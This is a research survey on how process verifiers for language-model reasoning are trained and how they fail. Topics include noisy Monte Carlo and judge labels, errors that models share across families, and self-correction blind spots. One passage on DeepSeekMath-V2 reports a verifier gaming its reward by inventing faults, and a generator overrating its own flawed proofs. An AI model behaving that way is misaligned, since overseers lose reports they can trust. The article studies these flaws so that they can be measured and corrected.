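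On GSM8K alone, Advani's rates were 44–63%, compared with 3.5% in *ProcessBench*. The two measurements aren't comparable. Advani had three language models score each step as 0, 0.5 or 1, and counted a chain as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. A four-step chain with two scores of 0.5 would therefore count as flawed, even if the other two steps scored 1. Their scores agreed reasonably well on a sample of 500 steps, but the models could have made the same mistakes.

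Comparing Advani's tasks is more informative because they were all scored the same way. The flawed share averaged 68% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, compared with 55% on GSM8K and 51% on multiple-choice science questions. The multiple-choice task had the lowest rate, so the number of answer options isn't the only factor. If the HotpotQA result holds more widely, final-answer labels are least reliable for fact-heavy questions, where a verifier would need to catch false facts.

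### Monte Carlo estimation

Monte Carlo estimation labels a reasoning step by the answers reached from it. In the version that Wang, Li and colleagues introduced, a model called the completer continues the chain from a given step several times, and a program compares the resulting answers with the reference answer. A hard label marks the step right if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, while a soft label is the share of continuations that do. If three of eight do, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

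The method needs no human annotators, and it worked well for selecting answers. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 256 candidate solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On 500 MATH problems, their process verifier picked a correct answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for majority voting.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a step's label estimates whether the completer can still reach the right answer from there, not whether the step itself is correct. A step can therefore be labelled correct when it is wrong, or the reverse.

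Suppose the completer recovers from a false step with probability r on each attempt. With N attempts, the false step gets a positive hard label with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N. If r is 10%, this is 34% for four attempts and 57% for eight. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer still succeeds only 10% of the time. All eight attempts fail 43% of the time, which gives the correct step a negative label. The false step and the correct step would get the same labels on average, because the completer succeeds equally often from both.

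More continuations therefore make a correct step less likely to be labelled wrong, but a false step more likely to be labelled correct. Wang, Li and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand, and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and a 70-billion-parameter completer. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false steps being labelled correct.

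A stronger completer doesn't solve the problem either. Fewer correct steps get mislabeled, but the completer also reaches the right answer from more false ones. Suppose a chain gives 1930 as the year the Empire State Building opened. A strong completer can write "Actually, it opened in 1931", subtract, and reach the correct answer, 42. The false date then gets a positive label. The verifier's training example ends at that date, so it doesn't include the correction.

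### How noisy are Monte Carlo labels?

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on part of PRM800K, the step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. Across seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hard Monte Carlo labels agreed with the human ones only 61–67% of the time. Larger completers didn't do better. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while two 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models reached about 66%.

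Xie and colleagues corrected the labels in two stages. First, they had a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step being labelled. If it did, they no longer counted the continuation as evidence that the step was correct. This raised agreement with the human labels to 67–71%.

The second stage targets the remaining label errors, especially correct steps that were mislabeled by chance. They trained a verifier on the corrected labels and used it to score the training data. Wherever the score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score. They then retrained the verifier and repeated the process with smaller thresholds.

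Two of their examples illustrate the two kinds of error. In the first, a step in the prime factorization of 10101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A verifier trained on uncorrected labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the first stage and 35.8 after the second. In the second example, a step correctly converts a base-3 number to 23 in base 10. The verifier trained on uncorrected labels scored it 40.3, and the final verifier scored it 89.1.

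The procedure raised the verifier's F1 score on *ProcessBench* from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second. F1 here is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one, so a low value for either pulls the score down.

The effect on selection was smaller. Xie and colleagues sampled eight candidates per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model on four mathematics sets. Selecting with the uncorrected verifier gave an average accuracy of 71.5%, below the 72.7% the model reached with a single answer. The corrected verifier reached 75.9%, but majority voting reached 75.8% without any verifier, so the correction mostly undid the harm from the bad labels.

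The method also leaves some errors in place. The first stage catches only explicit revisions, so it misses a false date if the completer uses the right one in its next step without noting the change. The second stage depends on the verifier's prediction differing from the label, so it misses errors the verifier has already learned to accept.

### Using a language model as judge

A language model can also label the wrong steps in a chain. Unlike Monte Carlo estimation, this evaluates the step itself. *ProcessBench* shows that the quality of the labels depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model of the time, scored 61.2, while the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Qwen found the first error in only 37% of incorrect Omni-MATH solutions but accepted 91% of the correct ones, so its labeling mistakes would mainly be wrong steps marked as correct.

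*SCAN* (2025) describes training a smaller verifier on a large model's verdicts as a way of distilling the large model's ability to detect errors. The verifier also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model has wrongly learned that the Empire State Building opened in 1930, it will mark that date correct in every chain, and adding more of its verdicts will not expose the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods. They labelled 860,000 solutions by Monte Carlo estimation and again with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge, and kept the roughly 40% for which both methods put the first error in the same place. A verifier trained on these solutions did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels. Requiring agreement removes many accidental errors, but a false step still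 passes if the completer can recover from it and the judge fails to notice it.

### Human annotation

Human labels also contain errors, though they are the usual standard for the other methods. Uesato and colleagues had people label the steps of GSM8K solutions, and Lightman and colleagues did the same for the harder MATH problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

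Errors in the human labels affect the comparison by Xie and colleagues. If a fifth of those labels were wrong at random, an automatic method that was right 77% of the time would agree with them only 66% of the time, because it would often be right where they were wrong. Monte Carlo labels may therefore be somewhat more accurate than their 61–67% agreement with the human labels suggests.

Annotation is hard even for experts. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each generated solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of the generated solutions.

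Among the solutions Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 96% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. The researchers acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, especially at olympiad level, and that discarding solutions may have removed the hardest problems.

Human annotators also label solutions from particular generators. Wang, Li and colleagues found that on MATH, a verifier trained on their automatic labels selected better answers than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. They suggested this was because their dataset was four times as large and because the PRM800K annotators had read solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

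### Comparing the labels

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of label and tested them in two ways. One test was error detection on *ProcessBench*. The other was selection from eight candidates, averaged over seven sets of mostly mathematical problems:

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | *ProcessBench* F1 | Accuracy of selection from eight |
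|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotation (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data. The verifiers' mistakes also resemble those in their labels. On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on the judge's labels passed 95% of sound solutions but found the error in 22% of faulty ones. The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels erred in both directions, passing 54% of sound solutions and finding the error in 12% of faulty ones.

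The order reverses for selection, though the differences are small and majority voting beat all three verifiers with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how selection is scored. A verifier that rejects a chain like D has found a real error, but the test counts this as rejecting a right answer. A verifier can therefore score higher by accepting bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

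Zhang and colleagues tested this tolerance on the *ProcessBench* solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. A verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the wrong step in 4% of them, on average across the four problem sets. The same model trained on human labels found it in 38%. None of seven public verifiers from other groups exceeded 28%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a verifier on a larger set of solutions, keeping only those on which the judge and Monte Carlo estimation agreed. It reached 54%, and a 72-billion-parameter version reached 58%.

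Four of the public verifiers each gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these process verifiers were behaving partly like outcome verifiers.

Human labels may not keep their advantage over a judge's, because the judge in this comparison was much weaker than o1-mini, which already beat every trained verifier in the study at finding errors. Monte Carlo and other indirect labels have a more basic weakness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) again found that a verifier trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low on *ProcessBench*, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for that benchmark.

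### What can a verifier learn from perfect labels?

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples a learner needs when every label is correct. In the simplest setting, the learner chooses from a finite set H of verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives random chains, each with a label and the position of the first wrong step, if any, and picks any verifier that matches all the labels and positions.

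A verifier that errs on at least a share ε of chains has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with all m examples. Adding up this probability over every verifier in H shows that

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to keep the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. With a million possible verifiers, about 370 labelled chains are enough for an error rate below 5% with 99% confidence. With a trillion, about 645 are enough. For infinite sets, a measure of flexibility called the VC dimension takes the place of ln |H|, and the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the chains' length.

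The guarantee is about agreement with the labels. If the labels come from matching final answers, more data will make the learner better at predicting whether an answer will match, but won't teach it to reject chains like D.

The guarantee also covers only chains from the same source as the training examples. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that is given the step the verifier rejected, replaces that step, and repeats the process until a chain passes. The accepted chain may be wrong, both because the model had many attempts and because its revised chains may be unlike anything in the training data.

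Before Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with reinforcement learning, choosing its answers with their verifier gave 37.3% accuracy on the MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After the training, the same verifier gave 41.1% and majority voting gave 42.3%. The researchers thought the verifier was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger generator.

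Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, trustable verification, which requires the verifier to reject every faulty chain on most problems, wherever the chain comes from. This is possible with few examples if each problem has only a few correct chains, the learner sees all of them, and the number of possible steps is finite. The learner can then use every departure from a correct chain as a negative example, and the number of problems it needs again grows with ln |H|. However, the verifier rejects any valid solution that isn't on the list of correct chains.

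The task becomes much harder if a problem has many correct chains and the learner sees only one at random. Suppose the chains for a single problem fall into 1,000 equal groups, one of which is faulty, and there are 1,000 possible verifiers, each of which rejects a different group. The learner sees only correct chains, so after 250 examples at least 750 groups remain unseen, including the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct chains must accept chains from about 250 unseen groups, so it has roughly a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty chain. In the worst case, the number of examples must grow in proportion to |H|, the number of possible verifiers. A million possible verifiers would require on the order of a million examples rather than a few hundred.

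A cautious learner can still avoid accepting faulty chains by accepting a chain only if every verifier that fits the examples would accept it. Until it has seen enough data, however, it rejects many valid chains.

Some sets of verifiers have a structure that greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose each step applies one of n rules, and a chain is sound if it uses only permitted rules. There are 2^n possible verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows only with n, because a rule that appears in one correct chain is permitted in every chain. Arithmetic fits this description fairly well, since a few rules cover many problems. But if each fact counts as its own rule, n is the number of facts, and the cautious verifier can't accept a date until that date has appeared in a correct chain.

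## Does a verifier share the errors of the model it checks?

A verifier shares an error with its generator when it accepts a false statement that the generator tends to write. Suppose both models have wrongly learned that the Empire State Building opened in 1930. The generator then writes that date, the verifier accepts it, and running the check again probably won't help. A blind spot is a kind of error that a verifier accepts every time or nearly every time. Blind spots do the most harm when they coincide with the generator's most common errors.

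### How two models come to share an error

The most direct cause of shared errors is training the generator and the verifier from the same pretrained model. Both then start with the same parametric knowledge, including false facts such as wrong dates.

Shared pretraining data can lead a verifier to make the same errors as the model it checks, even if their weights differ. If many web pages wrongly give 1930 as the year a building opened, models from several companies may learn that date.

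A verifier can also learn errors from the generator's outputs. Suppose the generator often gives a wrong year, such as 1930, in chains that still reach the reference answer. Final-answer labels mark those chains as correct, so the verifier learns to accept 1930, even if its base model had the right year.

All three causes end with a verifier that accepts B, so its error rate alone can't tell them apart. An experiment would have to change one thing at a time:

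| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | The verifier's base model | The labelled solutions it trains on | A verifier with a different base accepts fewer of the generator's errors |
| Shared pretraining data | Whether the data contain the false statement | The architecture and later training | Models that never saw the statement reject it |
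| Training on the generator's outputs | Which generator wrote the training solutions | The verifier's base model | The verifier accepts more errors from the generator it trained on than from others |

Two unrelated models can both fail a question because it is hard. But if they fail independently, they should seldom give the same wrong answer when many are possible. Matching wrong answers are therefore better evidence of a common cause than shared failures are. They are also more harmful, because a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept a wrong answer only if it has reached the same one.

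Most available evidence compares model families, such as Llama and Qwen. Models in a family come from one developer and often have similar architectures, data and training methods, so these comparisons don't separate the causes in the table.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on public benchmarks. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But the highest rate of agreement in the paper's examples, 99.87%, was between a Google model and one from the company Writer, and the two models have no publicly stated connection.

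More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. This limits what a developer can gain by replacing a weak verifier with a strong one from another company, because the strong verifier's remaining errors are more likely to be shared with the model it checks.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. Some of these questions may have a wrong reference answer, in which case the models were agreeing on the right one.

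The way error is defined can also inflate the correlation between models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that these come from overlapping training data and similar architectures and training from human feedback. However, it defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If one model always forecast 50% and another always forecast 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even though neither had learned anything from the data.

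Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

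n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1, they are worth one. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", so they shared a bias as well as finding the same items difficult. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

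Kohli also simulated judges that had the same accuracy at each level of difficulty but erred independently. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, and shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between that figure and the real panel's accuracy. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, which may not be what makes it hard for a model. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The panel was worth about two independent votes on a different task too, choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to what a verifier does.

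Judges' errors are correlated even when the judges come from different model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.53 if they came from the same family and 0.34 if they didn't. By Kohli's formula, 21 judges would be equivalent to 1.8 independent votes at a correlation of 0.53 and 2.7 at 0.34. Choosing judges from different families helps, but most of the redundancy remains. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

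The difference between 0.53 and 0.34 roughly indicates how much belonging to the same model family adds. The remaining 0.34 could come from shared pretraining data, similar training methods, or items that are hard for every model. None of these studies varied which model's solutions a judge was trained on.

### How error detection varies with the problem and the models

*Variation in Verification*, by Zhou and colleagues, tested GPT-4o and 14 open models in many combinations, with each model serving as both generator and verifier. The open models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were 2,347 school- to competition-level mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 questions that mostly tested reasoning about written passages and logical statements.

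Each generator wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the verifiers judged eight of them, half correct and half wrong where possible. The verifiers had no reference answer and wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognised correct solutions. As problems became easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

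Verifiers often seem to check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On hard problems their own answers are often wrong, so they reject correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem.

A verifier that answers the question itself and accepts only candidates that match its answer can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every correct candidate, accepts the wrong candidates that match its answer, and rejects those that chose the other wrong option. If the wrong candidates are evenly split, the true-accept rate is 0% and the true-reject rate is 50%, for an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the below-chance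 results on their hardest reasoning questions. In mathematics, where a wrong answer can take many values, two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance.

The generator's strength had the largest effect on error detection. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this as the effect of a stronger generator, but Qwen3-32B, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, is also from the verifier's family.

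The wider results suggest that the generator's strength matters. On all three kinds of task, nearly every verifier, whatever its family, rejected fewer errors from stronger generators. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger generators' errors didn't simply come from harder problems. It is unclear how much of the fall from 68% to 17% is due to the shared family.

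Strong generators' errors are also less obvious. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. Stronger generators' solutions had fewer of these flaws. A wrong solution from a strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. A verifier can miss such an error even if it would never make the same error itself, so a low true-reject rate doesn't prove that the verifier and generator share a false belief or a faulty method.

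Stronger verifiers helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying solutions. Verification accuracy was measured as the average of two rates: how often a verifier accepted correct solutions and how often it rejected incorrect ones. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even as verifiers became better at solving the problems. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their verification accuracy differed by about ten percentage points, so a model that can solve a problem may still overlook a mistake in another model's solution.

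Zhou and colleagues also tested two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict. These caught more errors on easier problems, but they too did worse at checking stronger generators.

### Errors that a model corrects only in a user's text

Models also treat the same error differently depending on where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, then let the model continue. In one example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but not when it appeared as the model's own answer.

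One test of 14 open models without reasoning training used trivial questions, GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes, and PRM800K solutions with real mistakes by a language model. On the GSM8K solutions, the models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own response.

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

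1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For Claude Sonnet 4 on the GSM8K errors, these accuracies were 65.5% and 97.4%, so the blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. The average blind spot for the 14 open models across all three datasets was 64.5%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) incorrectly cites this number as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. The number is a relative drop in accuracy, and the models hadn't made these errors themselves.

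The models' failure to correct errors in their own responses can't come from missing knowledge, because they could correct the same errors in a user's text. Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In ordinary instruction datasets, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training one Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Models with reasoning training had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better on errors in their own responses than on errors in a user's text.

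This is encouraging for verification, because a verifier usually receives the candidate as input rather than as its own unfinished response. Even a generator checking its own work may do better in a new session.

But a new session doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Tsui also collected errors that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of question. A verifier might catch more, because it only has to reject a wrong answer, while correcting an error requires finding the right one. In the snowballing experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised most of their own false claims, but they only had to judge each claim in isolation.

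### Does a model prefer its own answers?

Self-preference means a model rates its own output more highly than its quality justifies. A high acceptance rate for its own answers isn't enough to show this, because those answers may be better than the others it checks.

Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60 correctly. When the first model is used as a verifier, it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model produced them. It will accept 78 of its own answers (72 correct and 6 wrong) and 66 of the other model's (54 correct and 12 wrong). It accepts 12 more of its own answers only because more of them are correct.

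A fairer test compares how often the model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models. But a strong model's wrong answers may be harder for any verifier to reject, as Zhou and colleagues found. To rule this out, researchers can give the same wrong answers to other, equally capable verifiers. If only the model that wrote the answers accepts them, it has a bias towards its own work.

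*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how models checked their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family and solutions from other families. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and further training in reasoning could strengthen this tendency. A verifier from the generator's family might therefore favour the generator's solutions even though it didn't write them.

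### Do verifiers from another family do better?

If models share errors mainly within families, a verifier from a different family should catch more of them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that cross-family verification often improved results more than verification within a family, with an especially clear advantage over self-verification. Stronger models were less effective than weaker ones at checking themselves but more effective at checking models from other families.

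Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper method that doesn't ask the verifier for a verdict. The verifier reads the question and the generator's answer, and the method records the probability it gives to each token of the answer. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the verifier's probability for token t, given the question and the tokens before it. For an answer of one token, CMP is 2 if the verifier gives that token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives it 0.01. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so CMP is high and flags a likely error.

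The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, CMP averaged 0.73 across 15 pairs of models. The generator's perplexity on its own answer averaged 0.61, so a second model added information the first one lacked.

The results varied widely between pairs. TriviaQA, in the table, is a set of trivia questions, which the researchers asked both with and without a passage to consult. A dash means that the paper has no result for that pair:

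| Generator | Verifier | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.82 | – | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.42 | – | 0.66 |
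| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.61 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU, it matters more that the verifier differs from the generator than that it is more capable. The best pair on that benchmark, OLMo 7B and Qwen 7B, were similar in size but came from different families, and a larger gap in accuracy between generator and verifier didn't improve the signal. On TriviaQA with a passage, a stronger verifier did help.

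The table doesn't show that a verifier from a different family is better, though. The two smallest generators each had a larger verifier from their own family and one of similar size from another family. The same-family verifier scored higher in six of the seven comparisons, and in the seventh, Llama 1B on GSM8K, the two scored almost the same. The study included no pairs of similar-sized models from the same family, which would have been the most direct test.

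One reason may be that CMP also measures how familiar the wording is. A verifier can give a correct answer a low probability because it would have phrased it differently, and this is less likely when both models come from the same family. The wording may also explain the scores below 0.5 on TriviaQA. The researchers used the same reading of the answer to calculate how uncertain the verifier was about each next token, regardless of which token the generator had chosen. This measure scored 0.84 for OLMo 7B and 0.77 for Mistral 7B with the same verifier and questions, so the verifier's output contained information about the errors that CMP did not capture.

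Disagreement is useful only when the verifier doesn't share the error. When Llama 8B checked OLMo 7B's answers on MMLU, average CMP was 154 times as high if only OLMo was wrong as it was if both models were right. CMP showed no comparable rise when both were wrong.

For arithmetic, having the verifier solve the problem itself worked much better than CMP. On GSM8K, checking whether the two models gave the same final answer scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for CMP. On MMLU the two methods were about equal. Asking the verifier whether an answer was correct, without letting it reason first, scored 0.52 on MMLU, which is close to guessing.

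### Verifiers that hallucinate

A generative verifier writes its own reasoning chain, which makes its verdict easier to check, but that chain can contain hallucinations too. For example, the verifier may reject candidate A, which is sound, after wrongly changing its 1931 to 1930. It may also accept the false statement in candidate B after inventing a 1930 opening ceremony that supports it.

Training can encourage invented faults if it rewards only the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered this problem when they built a system to write and check mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to list the faults in a proof and then predict its score. Its reward was

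1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because it leaves out a case in step 6. A verifier that predicts that score but attributes it to a nonexistent error in step 2 gets the full reward of 1.

To prevent this, the researchers added a second check, which they call meta-verification:

1. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1. They considered whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the predicted score.
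2. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these expert scores. It receives the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, lists any faults in the analysis, and then scores it.
3. They continued training the verifier with a new reward that multiplied the old one by the meta-verifier's score.

In the example, if a meta-verifier gives the analysis 0 for inventing the error in step 2, the verifier's reward falls from 1 to 0. The verifier now gets the full reward only if both its score and its reasons are correct.

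The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to increase this quality score, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

Meta-verification catches invented faults but not missed ones, because an analysis that reports no faults gives it nothing to confirm. To find more of the real faults, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each new proof. When an analysis reported faults, the meta-verifier assessed it several times, and a majority vote decided whether the faults were real. They labelled the proof with the lowest score if enough of the analyses that gave that score passed, and with 1 if no analysis found a real fault. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

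This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure for this agreement.

They also found that a generator without special training tended to rate its own proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the generator to write an assessment after each proof. The quality of the proof determined 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and honesty of the assessment determined the other 24%, so the generator could earn more reward by reporting a flaw it couldn't fix.

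The final system used one model both to write and to check proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then repeatedly revised the best proofs. Experts judged it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

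These results show that a shared base model doesn't make verification useless, at least in mathematics. A proof includes its reasoning, so a verifier can find a gap by rechecking the steps. Repeated checks are less useful for candidate B, because if the model's weights contain the wrong date, the generator, verifier and meta-verifier may all confirm it.

### Why to test a verifier on its own generator's errors

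Researchers often test verifiers on artificial errors, which are easy to produce and label. They change a number or a step in a correct solution and check whether the verifier detects the error. The results can be misleading because the generator may never make those errors, and the verifier may miss the ones the generator does make. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions on test sets of this kind, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would detect any particular generator's errors.

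Tsui's data allow a comparison of artificial and real errors for two models. In each case the error was in the user's message, and the percentages show how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

| Source of the errors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 inserted them into GSM8K solutions | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Another model made them (PRM800K) | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| The model made them itself (GSM8K and MATH) | 12.4% | 12.5% |

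Qwen2.5-7B does far better than Llama-3.1-8B on artificial errors, but the two models do equally well on their own errors. Part of the drop is due to selection, since a model's own errors come from problems it finds hard. The last row also includes only 105 errors for Llama and 64 for Qwen. But the same selection occurs whenever a verifier shares its generator's weaknesses, so the last row is closer to what a model would face when checking its own work.

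Han argues more generally that a verifier's false-accept rate varies from error to error, and that what matters is how it is distributed over the generator's own mistakes. A verifier may be excellent at catching random errors and still accept most of the errors its generator tends to make.

Han suggests running the verifier at least twice on each wrong candidate. Suppose it accepts 30 of 100 wrong candidates on each run. If the verdicts were independent, about nine candidates would pass both times. If 24 pass both times, the verifier is mostly accepting the same errors, and further runs will remove few of them. The correlation between the two verdicts is

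(0.24 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70)

or about 0.71. This limits the accuracy that repeated checks can achieve.

The test candidates should come from the generator that the verifier will check, on the same kinds of questions, and someone has to establish independently which candidates are wrong. The test also needs repeating whenever the generator changes, because a verifier that rejected 68% of one model's errors may reject only 17% of its replacement's.

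## Is a false fact harder to detect than a faulty step?

False facts should be harder to detect than faulty steps. A verifier can find the wrong subtraction in candidate C by redoing it, but to find the false date in candidate B it needs the Empire State Building's actual opening date.

This doesn't make every faulty step easy to find. A verifier that easily spots a wrong capital city may miss a gap in an olympiad proof. Some false facts contradict other statements in the chain, and a verifier can catch those by reading carefully. But a verifier can redo a doubtful derivation repeatedly, while extra reasoning about an isolated fact helps only if the model has at least partly learned that fact.

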